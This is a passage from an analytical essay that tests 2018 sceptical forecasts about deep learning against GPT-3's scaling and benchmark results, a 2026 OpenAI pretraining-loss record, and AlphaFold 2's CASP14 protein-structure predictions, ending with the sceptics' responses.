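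Kaplan and colleagues also varied the shape of their networks, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide. With the number of parameters held constant, this changed the loss by only a few percent. This matters for the scaling claim because a critic might otherwise attribute the gains of larger models to better design. Kaplan and colleagues ended their summary by forecasting that larger language models would perform better than current ones.

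### GPT-3

OpenAI tested that forecast within months. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's design with one change to the attention mechanism and trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The largest is called GPT-3. They started with 45 terabytes of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then filtered it for similarity to good writing and removed duplicates. This left 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. They added the enlarged WebText, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. During training, they sampled the better sources more often than their size warranted.

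The eight models varied 1,400-fold in size and compute, but each was trained on 300 billion tokens from this mixture. They are therefore the best evidence from the period on the scaling claim. The loss kept falling along the earlier power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of GPT-3 and the best earlier system on each of seven tests. Most of the earlier systems had been fine-tuned for the test.

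| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.0 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.0 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions (detailed facts) | 44.5 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 84.6 | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 78.5 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
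| RACE-h (high-school English exams) | 90.0 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | 76.1 | – | – | 49.4 |

LAMBADA matters most here because other researchers had just used it to argue against scaling. In this test, a model predicts the last word of a passage, which requires the context of a whole paragraph. Doubling model size had raised accuracy by only 1.5% between the two previous record holders. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues concluded that scaling hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points zero-shot and 18 few-shot.

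Some of that gain came from the prompt. A LAMBADA answer must be exactly one word that ends the sentence. An ordinary language model has no indication of this, but a few fill-in-the-blank examples make it clear. With such examples, even a smaller version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. But the examples helped only models that were large enough. They raised the full GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

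On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 71.2% of questions correctly with examples in the prompt and without looking anything up. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, had scored 50.1% after fine-tuning. The best earlier system had scored 68.0%, but it could search 21 million documents. Accuracy rose smoothly with size across the eight GPT-3 models, and Brown and colleagues suggested that larger networks store more facts.

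Arithmetic improved much more abruptly with model size. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested each model on 2,000 problems of each type, written in plain English, and counted only exact answers. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. It got about 25% with four digits and under 10% with five. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems about half the time and every other type less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers, since a search of the training data for the three-digit problems found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Its mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggested that it was attempting the calculation.

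To test GPT-3's writing, the researchers had several of the models write articles of about 200 words from the headlines and subtitles of 25 news stories. For each model, around 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged which were which. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The readers were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model, 76% about the smallest member of the GPT-3 family and 52% about GPT-3 itself. The result for GPT-3 was also 52% with articles of about 500 words. However, the test only measured whether the articles sounded like news. It didn't check their accuracy, and GPT-3 had no access to the facts behind the headlines.

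These scores depend on the test questions being new to the model, which is hard to guarantee when the training data is a large part of the web. Brown and colleagues tried to remove any overlap before training, but a bug left some in, so they rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that shared no run of 13 words with the training data. Most scores barely changed. On LAMBADA, where much of the test overlapped with the training data, the score changed by less than half a point. They flagged the scores on two other tests, one of them a pronoun test related to Winogrande, as possibly inflated.

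### Where size did not help

The clearest failure is on WiC, in the bottom row of the table. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Half the answers are yes, so GPT-3's 49.4% is no better than chance. The researchers tried several phrasings without success.

In ANLI, another test that involves comparing two texts, a model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test uses questions selected because they had fooled earlier language models. Guessing gives about 33%, and every model smaller than GPT-3 scored almost exactly that. GPT-3 did somewhat better in the third and last round of questions, where it closed nearly half the gap between guessing and the best fine-tuned system. This could have been a failure or the beginning of an ability that appears only in very large models, and in May 2020 nobody could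 tell which.

Brown and colleagues reported other weaknesses. GPT-3's longer texts were repetitive, lost coherence and sometimes contained contradictions. GPT-3 also had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. It could remove stray punctuation from inside a word two-thirds of the time, but none of the eight models could spell a word backwards.

### Was the gain qualitative?

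GPT-3 had about 2,900 times as many parameters as AlexNet, so it easily meets the size condition. Piekniewski also asked for training "in days", and it is less certain that GPT-3 meets that condition. Kaplan and colleagues estimate training compute at six operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3. A machine that sustained 10¹⁷ operations per second would need more than five weeks. Few people would defend the claim on that ground, since training speed has little to do with whether a larger network is better.

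The condition "qualitatively better" is harder to test because it is undefined. The most natural evidence that GPT-3 meets it is an ability that small models lack and a large one has. Three-digit arithmetic is one example. Another is in-context learning, the ability to do new tasks from a few examples, which *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, describes as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities*, which summarises a 2020 meeting of researchers about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came from only a larger model and more data.

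There are two good reasons for doubt. The first is the scoring, which counts a three-digit answer as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right 60% of the time, it will get all three right about 22% of the time. If it improves to 95% per digit, that rises to 86%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and the smooth decline in loss suggests that something like this was happening. This objection explains why the ability seemed to appear abruptly, but the ability is still real, because someone who needs a sum done needs the whole answer to be right.

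The other doubt is whether GPT-3 learned anything from the examples in its prompts or only recognised tasks that were already in its training data. Brown and colleagues were unsure. They reasoned that translation must come from the training data, because a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to teach French. Unscrambling words looks more like new learning, because GPT-3 could hardly do it without examples. They also gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, much like Marcus's "schmister". After reading that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote a sentence about an uncle who had given one as a gift. The researchers showed only a handful of these sentences, but said they had not selected them.

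On balance, the gain was qualitative in the sense that matters for the forecast. Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a new task well usually meant collecting thousands of examples and training it again. With GPT-3, a paragraph of instructions was often enough, though it rarely worked as well as retraining. The gain was also uneven, and nobody could have predicted from the scaling law that three-digit subtraction would improve enormously while WiC stayed at chance.

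### Whether web text answers the data objection

GPT-3 is a counterexample to Piekniewski's view that only simulated games could supply enough data. Its training text came from web pages and books, needed no human labels, and was so plentiful that training used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl data. In 2018 he was thinking of labelled pictures, which were in limited supply.

His other point, that extra compute achieves little without far more data, held up much better. GPT-3 had vastly more data than AlexNet's million or so pictures, so it doesn't show what a larger model would have achieved without more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that making the best use of a thousand times more compute would take only about 6.5 times more text. The Chinchilla study revised this in 2022, finding that data should grow about as fast as the model, which means roughly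 32 times more text for the same increase in compute. That is closer to Piekniewski's intuition than to OpenAI's estimate.

Later evidence also supports the emphasis on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models by combining the published training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each of those years. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The models used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so the proportions could be different at full scale. The experiments also measure the quality of data more than its quantity, a distinction Piekniewski had not discussed.

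GPT-3 still learned very inefficiently. Brown and colleagues noted that it trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. This inefficiency was Marcus's first complaint about deep learning, and training on more text does not address it.

### The narrower reading, about images

A defender of Piekniewski could argue that his claim was about vision, since he asked about a larger AlexNet, and that a language model therefore doesn't test it. His heading, "Deep learning (does not) scale", counts against this reading, but the examples in that section support it.

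The most relevant result from the period is the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (October 2020). They cut each picture into small square patches and fed the sequence to a transformer, as if each patch were a word. Until then, the best image systems had relied on convolutional networks, the family AlexNet belongs to, which have the local structure of images built into their design. After training on a large collection of pictures, the transformer did very well against the best convolutional networks on ImageNet and several smaller tests, and it needed substantially less compute to train.

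This is good evidence against the idea that deep learning for vision had reached its limit by 2018, but weaker evidence about scale. The largest Vision Transformer had 632 million parameters, around ten times as many as AlexNet and far short of the thousandfold increase in the claim. It also needed less compute than its rivals, so its results don't show that more compute brings large gains. And ImageNet had little room left for a qualitative improvement. Nobody in the period trained an image network a thousand times larger than AlexNet and tested it on something harder, so on the narrow reading the claim remained untested at the end of 2020.

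### Cost, reliability and loss

GPT-3 gives some support to Pesenti's worry about cost. When Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had let test questions into the training data, they did not retrain the model because it would have cost too much. They also warned that a model of this size was expensive and inconvenient to use. OpenAI's ability to pay for a network of 175 billion parameters in 2020 is little evidence that anyone could pay for one a hundred times larger.

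A good average score does not make a model reliable. Getting 80% of three-digit additions right is impressive for a text predictor, but a calculator with that accuracy would be useless. Users could not work out from any of the scores above which answers to trust, and Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3's confidence was not necessarily well matched to its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

OpenAI's researchers also doubted that prediction alone would be enough. The loss counts every token equally, so getting an article wrong adds as much to it as getting a date wrong, if the model gave the correct token the same probability in both cases. For this and other reasons, including the model's lack of contact with the physical world, they thought that scaling up pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits". It would probably have to be supplemented by other methods, such as reinforcement learning,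 in which a model gets a reward for good outputs. The paper that sceptics now have to answer therefore also predicted a limit of some kind, though its researchers disagreed with Piekniewski about how far away it was.

### What the loss record of 2026 adds

A much longer record became available on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Base models are networks that have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Pachocki argued that their loss is key to understanding how AI advances. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, released in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about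 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times faster.

Text prediction came closest to stalling between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between the two models, which were almost three years apart. OpenAI's models still improved greatly, but nearly all of the improvement came after the text prediction stage, above all from training models to reason at length before answering. A forecaster who had said in 2022 that text prediction was about to stall would therefore have looked right about OpenAI for three years.

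The sudden drop that followed has several possible explanations, with different implications for scaling. The pseudonymous author gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI tried and failed for two years to train larger base models, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat stretch reflects trouble at one company and is weak evidence about the limits of the method. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may result from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. A change in how the models split text into tokens may also have affected the comparison between GPT-4 and later models.

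The record also doesn't show how much compute went into each model. Raschka takes it as proof that text prediction has not reached a plateau, but would like to see the same chart plotted against compute. Without compute figures, the record cannot confirm or refute a scaling law. Under a power law, if compute grows by a constant factor each year, the loss should fall by a little less each year than the year before. A sevenfold acceleration therefore needs some other cause, such as a jump in spending, better data or better methods. The drop is strong evidence that the method was still producing improvements in 2026, but much weaker evidence that size alone was responsible.

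The same data also shows that models with similar loss can differ in ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their loss was about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a general measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 scaling law and is now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a base model will be. But he stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

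The opposite mismatch can also occur, as when OpenAI's loss fell suddenly but two broad indices of capability showed no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives a possible explanation that METR researchers offered on 5 December: models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual research.

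## Testing the usefulness claim against AlphaFold 2

In May 2018 Piekniewski complained that DeepMind had shown little of use outside games. AlphaFold 2 is the obvious evidence against this, because biologists had been trying to predict the shapes of proteins for about fifty years. The evidence is also more reliable than for GPT-3, because scientists outside DeepMind set and marked AlphaFold 2's test, while OpenAI ran GPT-3's tests itself.

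### The problem of protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules called residues once they join the chain. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. The order of the residues, called the sequence, is easy to find because genes specify it. In a survey talk, *How is AI impacting science?*, Nielsen (2023) puts the cost at no more than cents per protein. Finding the shape routinely takes months of laboratory work. In X-ray crystallography, for example, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and work out the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. When DeepMind announced the result in *AlphaFold* (2020), it counted 180 million known sequences and only about 170,000 known structures.

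The chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure, so a computer ought to be able to work out the structure from the sequence. It can't try every shape, since by one estimate a typical protein has around 10³⁰⁰ possible ones. Some researchers simulated the physical forces between atoms, which worked for a few small proteins but took too much computing for larger ones. Others compared related proteins from different species. These usually have similar shapes, so a known structure can serve as a template for an unknown one. Researchers also looked for positions in the chain that tend to change together across species, because the residues there probably touch in the folded protein.

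### Why CASP is a strong test

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did poorly in real use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", the prediction of structures the researchers already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to rule this out. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved but not made public, or are about to solve. They send out the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to return predictions. Independent assessors, who know the teams only by number, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

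*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the 2020 round (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), covers 215 methods from 97 research groups in 19 countries. The organisers divided the proteins into 96 targets for scoring and graded them by difficulty. The hardest category, free modelling, contains targets with no detectable resemblance to any known structure.

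A network cannot have memorised an unpublished structure, and DeepMind could not choose which proteins it would be tested on. The other teams' scores also show whether the year's targets were easy. These features make the test much stronger than most AI benchmarks, including those used for GPT-3, where OpenAI had to search its own training data for leaked test questions.

Even so, the assessors were suspicious. In August 2020, when they knew DeepMind's team only as group 427, one of them said that either the group was close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Andrei Lupas, another assessor, suggested a further check. His laboratory had X-ray data for a membrane protein from an archaeon, a single-celled microbe, but had failed for almost a decade to work out the structure from the data, so there was no answer to leak. The laboratory solved the structure easily by using AlphaFold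 2's prediction as a starting guess. Other teams' models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be used this way.

### What the scores mean

CASP's main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each residue is from its true position. It then takes the percentage of residues that fall within each of four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), and averages them:

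GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 60% of residues are within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 85. Lupas and colleagues and the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), give roughly the same guide to the scale:

- **20:** little better than a random shape.
- **50:** the overall fold is right, but many details are wrong.
- **70:** the fold is right both overall and locally.
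- **90:** nearly all the details are right, and the prediction is competitive with an experiment.

The last threshold is informal. Experimental structures contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would be unlikely to score 100. Moult treats about 90 as the level of experimental accuracy, while Lupas and colleagues put it at 95.

### From 40 to 87 on the hardest targets

Progress had largely stalled between 2002 and 2016. According to Nielsen, the winners typically scored between 30 and 50 on the free-modelling targets through the 2010s. At CASP13, in December 2018, six months after Piekniewski's post, the best scores on hard targets rose from about 40 to over 60. DeepMind's first AlphaFold ranked first, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. Other leading groups had also turned to deep learning, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that DeepMind's methods that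 year built directly on ideas from the CASP community.

AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 in the free-modelling category. About two-thirds of the targets scored above 90. Another group had a better model for only four of them. On the hardest targets, the second-best models generally scored below 60, the level that had looked impressive two years earlier.

The error in ångströms shows the same gap. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, Nature, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next-best group. The backbone is the protein's main chain without its side groups, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. DeepMind's announcement had given a backbone error of about 1.6 Å. The paper's figure is lower because it leaves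 out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each prediction.

By AlQuraishi's count, only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of the five were for proteins in larger complexes, where a protein's shape depends on neighbours that the teams had no information about. Laboratories had determined the other two structures by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution. One of these two proteins is flexible and has no single fixed shape. For the other, the prediction agreed better with the raw laboratory data than the official structure did, so the low score was partly due to the experiment.

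Because CASP14 had only ninety-odd targets, Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had published after its training data ended and that had no close relative in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å. These were whole chains, which are harder to predict than the separate sections that CASP scores, so the result suggests that AlphaFold 2's accuracy at CASP14 was not due to chance.

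### How AlphaFold 2 works

The first AlphaFold worked in two stages. According to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, a network with 21 million parameters estimated the distances between pairs of residues, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. For the second version, DeepMind built a network of 93 million parameters that predicts the positions of atoms directly from sequences, so back-propagation can adjust every part of it to reduce the error in the final shape.

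A prediction starts with ordinary search programs, which look through databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the target protein. They line these up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. This table contains the correlated mutations described earlier. If any relatives have known structures, AlphaFold 2 can add a few of those structures as templates.

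The alignment then goes to the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks that use attention, as GPT-2 and GPT-3 do. Each block updates two tables, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of residues. If two columns of the alignment change together, the block alters the entry for the corresponding pair of residues, and the pair entries in turn affect which columns the network compares most closely. Other operations work on triangles of residues. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, A and C cannot be far apart, so the entries for the first two pairs help to correct the third.

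The structure module turns the result into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid body, starts them all at the same point, and moves and rotates them over several rounds. Neighbours in the chain can separate during this stage, which lets the network adjust every part of the protein at once. A conventional physics program repairs any remaining breaks at the end, but this doesn't improve the accuracy score.

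Finally, the whole network runs again with its own output as an extra input, making four passes in all. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling. To track how the predicted shape changed, they trained additional structure modules that showed it after every Evoformer block, giving 192 snapshots per protein. For one bacterial transport protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, the network rearranged the shape several times and used nearly its full depth before settling on one.

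DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly on structures released by 30 April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results. It then used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins for which none was known, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. It also trained the network to fill in hidden residues in the alignments, much as a language model is trained to predict text.

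### Knowing which predictions to trust

GPT-3 gave users no dependable sign of which answers were wrong. AlphaFold 2 does much better, because it gives every residue a confidence score called pLDDT. This is the network's estimate of the residue's lDDT, a score of up to 100 that compares the distances between nearby atoms in the prediction with those in the real structure.

Jumper and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's estimates of its own accuracy with its real accuracy scores for 10,795 recent protein chains. The estimates were very close on average. A chain with a confidence score of 90 had a real score of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, so the confidence score accounts for a little under 60% of the variation in accuracy between chains. A biologist can use it to sort good predictions from bad ones, but some predictions will be more or less accurate than their score suggests.

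CASP's organisers independently checked the error estimates for individual residues. AlphaFold 2's estimates scored 0.91 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of its least accurate estimates were for targets whose experimental structure was in doubt, including the NMR targets, so its real performance may have been slightly better.

### What the result tests

A laboratory known for games had used deep learning to solve a practical problem set by other scientists, which is a counterexample to the broad reading of the usefulness claim. The predictions were already useful in 2020. CASP14 models helped researchers solve difficult structures besides the membrane protein from Lupas's laboratory, and correct a mistake in an experimental structure.

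AlphaFold 2 counts against Piekniewski's claim more than against his reason for it, that systems like AlphaGo Zero depend on simulated data. AlphaFold 2 had no simulator. It learned from fewer than 170,000 experimental structures, far fewer examples than AlexNet's million or so pictures, and from a large supply of sequences. It learned mostly from examples with known answers, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. DeepMind therefore got beyond games by training its network differently, which doesn't refute his argument about self-play.

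The result has little bearing on the scaling claim. AlphaFold 2 had 93 million parameters, about one and a half times as many as AlexNet, while GPT-3 had around 1,900 times as many as AlphaFold 2. Training one network took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which DeepMind described as modest by the standards of large AI models. AlQuraishi's *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) credits clever software engineering more than computing power, the opposite of what he had expected before he read the details.

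AlphaFold 2 also doesn't test the forecasts about driving or general intelligence, because it only predicts protein structures. Biologists can check a doubtful structure before they rely on it, whereas a self-driving car has to act at once, and a mistake can kill someone. A scientific success doesn't show that investors will keep paying for AI, or even that DeepMind will make money for Google, which was part of Piekniewski's complaint.

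Protein structure also suited deep learning unusually well, because decades of experiments had produced clean data and researchers agreed on how to measure success. An audience member at Nielsen's talk asked whether AI would be as useful for problems without such data. Nielsen would have doubted it a year earlier but had since changed his mind, partly because training on ordinary text seemed to make language models better at writing code. That evidence concerns later language models, though, so in 2020 a sceptic could reasonably have treated proteins as a special case.

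### Learning or built-in knowledge?

DeepMind put a good deal of biology and geometry into AlphaFold 2's design. The alignments reflect what biologists knew about evolution, and the triangle operations reflect how distances work in space. In an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus called AlphaFold 2 "a neurosymbolic system", meaning one that combines neural networks with classical AI. If its success came mostly from the built-in knowledge, it is weaker evidence about deep learning.

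Jumper and colleagues describe their method as a combination of physical and bioinformatics approaches, with few hand-written rules. For example, AlphaFold 2 places hydrogen bonds correctly without being given a formula for scoring them. CASP's organisers had assumed since 2008 that atomic accuracy would require a final stage of physical simulation. They now think this was probably wrong, since no prediction refined in that way came close to AlphaFold 2's unrefined ones.

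The most direct evidence comes from the paper's ablations, experiments in which the researchers remove a component, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy it loses. They ran these on 87 CASP14 targets and 2,261 other protein chains, and concluded that many mechanisms contribute. AlQuraishi was most surprised by the result for the structure module's special form of attention, which works directly in three dimensions. Many researchers had expected it to be the key to the system, but removing it barely changed performance as long as recycling was kept. Removing both reduced accuracy considerably. AlQuraishi also reads the results as showing that recycling alone matters little, but Jumper and colleagues say that it contributes markedly to accuracy.

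DeepMind's two kinds of triangle operation were also partly interchangeable. A network with either one alone could still predict structures very accurately, though using both worked better. Training the network to fill in hidden residues mattered most for proteins with few known relatives.

These findings are evidence against the idea that a single piece of built-in biology explains the success. They can't show how well a network with no such knowledge would have done, because no ablation removed all of it at once. According to AlQuraishi, DeepMind mostly used its knowledge to arrange the network so that related pieces of information could easily influence each other, and left training to work out how, rather than imposing rules that the output had to obey. The triangle operations, for instance, make it easier for the network to learn consistent distances but don't enforce them.

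Later experiments with OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2 by Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, make the design look more important. Nielsen reports that when trained on only 1,000 randomly chosen structures, OpenFold did slightly better than the first AlphaFold. With 10,000, it came close to the version trained on the full archive. A general-purpose network would be unlikely to learn so much from 1,000 examples, so the architecture and the alignments must help a lot. But OpenFold also reached about the first AlphaFold's level after the researchers removed 95% of the known fold types from its training data, so it had evidently learned something more general than a catalogue of shapes.

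The alignments themselves matter a great deal to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, which falls substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases, made up mostly of sequences from environmental samples, the average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points, although removing either one alone lowered it by less than a point. Biologists had collected those sequences, and the structures used for training, over decades. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, gives that work a large share of the credit, alongside the neural networks.

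This evidence suggests that deep learning and biological knowledge both contributed to AlphaFold 2's success. How much each contributed hardly matters for the usefulness claim, because a practical method can use any amount of biological knowledge. It matters more for the understanding claim, which is about what deep learning can do alone, so AlphaFold 2 is a poor test of that claim.

### Predicting a shape is not explaining how it folds

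Headlines in 2020 said that AI had solved "protein folding", a phrase that covers several problems. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's finished structure. It does not describe how the chain folds into that structure, or how the protein later moves and changes shape when it binds to something else. Snapshots from inside the network show successive predictions of the structure, though they can look like a film of a protein folding. AlQuraishi, who had not expected such accurate predictions until the end of the decade, considers the structure problem essentially solved for single proteins and the folding process a separate question.

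Kryshtafovych and colleagues also call the structure problem solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins". They discuss the objection that a real protein folds without using the sequences of related proteins, and reply that AlphaFold 2 sometimes succeeds with only one sequence. They are less sure what the network has learned. In several targets it placed the atoms around a zinc ion or a haem group correctly, though the calculation included neither. It can't have been working out the forces in the usual way, because the zinc or haem helps to hold those atoms in place.

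AlphaFold 2 seems to have learned something general about which protein shapes are plausible. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* gave it candidate structures without information from related sequences and ranked them by its confidence. This picked out good candidates more reliably than any of the methods entered for that task at CASP14. Still, as Nielsen notes, 93 million parameters are not an explanation in the ordinary sense, and nobody has extracted a simple set of folding principles from them.

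### Use and limits since 2020

DeepMind published the method and released the code in July 2021. A week later, it released predictions for nearly all human proteins. Decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the residues in those proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). By 2023, the public database held about 215 million predicted structures. At CASP15, in 2022, no group stood out as DeepMind had. Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023) found in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* that most of the best groups were using AlphaFold 2 in some form.

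Structural biologists took up AlphaFold 2 quickly. *Present Impact of AlphaFold2 Revolution on Structural Biology* (Goulet and Cambillau, 2022) described it as becoming an essential step in any project in the field. Several biologists told Nielsen that nobody would accept a prediction as true on its own, but that it could save months of work as a starting point. The effect on medicine is less direct. AlQuraishi expected little short-term change in drug discovery, because most of the cost comes long after researchers know the shape of the target protein.

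In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, as the 2025 review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* notes. The prize is good evidence that chemists consider the work important, which is relevant to the usefulness claim, but it is not evidence about AI in general.

CASP14 had already exposed most of AlphaFold 2's limits. It is weaker on proteins whose shape depends on contact with different proteins, and it can miss the behaviour of flexible ones. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* summarises an earlier study that compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with NMR data for four CASP14 proteins. The predictions fitted the data very well for three of the proteins, but not for the flexible one. Studies disagree on whether AlphaFold 2 handles the effects of mutations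 well. CASP has accordingly widened its scope, and its 2024 round included proteins with alternative shapes, proteins bound to small molecules, and RNA, as Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues describe in *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (2025).

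## How Filip Piekniewski and Rodney Brooks responded to the results

Piekniewski and Brooks, two of the sceptics, published reviews of the year within five weeks of the CASP14 announcement, Piekniewski on 30 December 2020 and Brooks on 1 January 2021. Both discussed AlphaFold 2, but only Brooks discussed GPT-3, and neither thought 2020 had changed much.

A forecaster faced with an awkward result can accept it, call it irrelevant, reinterpret the forecast, or say that the predicted event will come later. None of these is dishonest in itself. Calling a result irrelevant is most believable if the forecaster said beforehand what would count. Reinterpreting a forecast is suspicious if the forecaster used a stricter interpretation when that was more convenient. Saying the event will come later is reasonable if the forecaster sets a new deadline. Some forecasters don't mention the result at all,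 and a scorer can't treat that as agreement or disagreement.

### Piekniewski on GPT-2

In May 2019, Piekniewski wrote in *AI circus, mid 2019 update* that nothing in the past year had changed his mind and that the AI bubble was bursting. He thought that deep learning, as a science, well deserved the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, which three of its founders had just received. But while he found the text produced by GPT-2, then three months old, reasonable-looking, he could not see how anyone would use it for fake news, spam or "anything beyond amusement".

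Piekniewski's best argument was that nobody could check the result, because OpenAI had announced GPT-2 without releasing the full model, saying that people might misuse it. He wrote that until OpenAI released the model, the text might as well come from hired people. This was a fair complaint, and OpenAI answered it by publishing the full model that November. He also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told an audience that the company had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. Altman planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to earn a return for investors. Piekniewski concluded that OpenAI had turned into "a total scam".

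Piekniewski's word "amusement" was close to right for GPT-2 itself, which answered questions poorly. But his scaling claim was about what much larger networks would do, and he judged an early result as if it were a finished product. His remark about spam looked worse within four years. In his March 2023 essay *What Will Transformers Transform?*, Brooks cites the editor of a science fiction magazine whose submissions had risen almost a hundredfold in a few months, mostly because of stories written with chatbots. Those chatbots were far stronger than GPT-2 but worked in the same way.

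In November 2019, Piekniewski published a blog post written mostly by GPT-2, which he had prompted with pieces of his own articles. The post opens with an unidentified study from "the summer of 2014", moves on to Uber and public safety, and concludes that safe public transport requires building systems "on a much higher level". He asked readers to imagine whether future historians of the 2010s would be impressed or would wonder what people had been thinking. The sample supports his view that GPT-2 could produce text that resembled an article but had no substance. It does not show whether a larger model would have the same fault.

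### Why driving counted for more

Piekniewski cared little about generated text because the problem that consistently mattered to him was perceiving and acting in the physical world. In the May 2019 post, he explained why he thought deep learning was badly suited to that problem. He was replying to a tweet by OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba that was hopeful about Tesla's self-driving cars.

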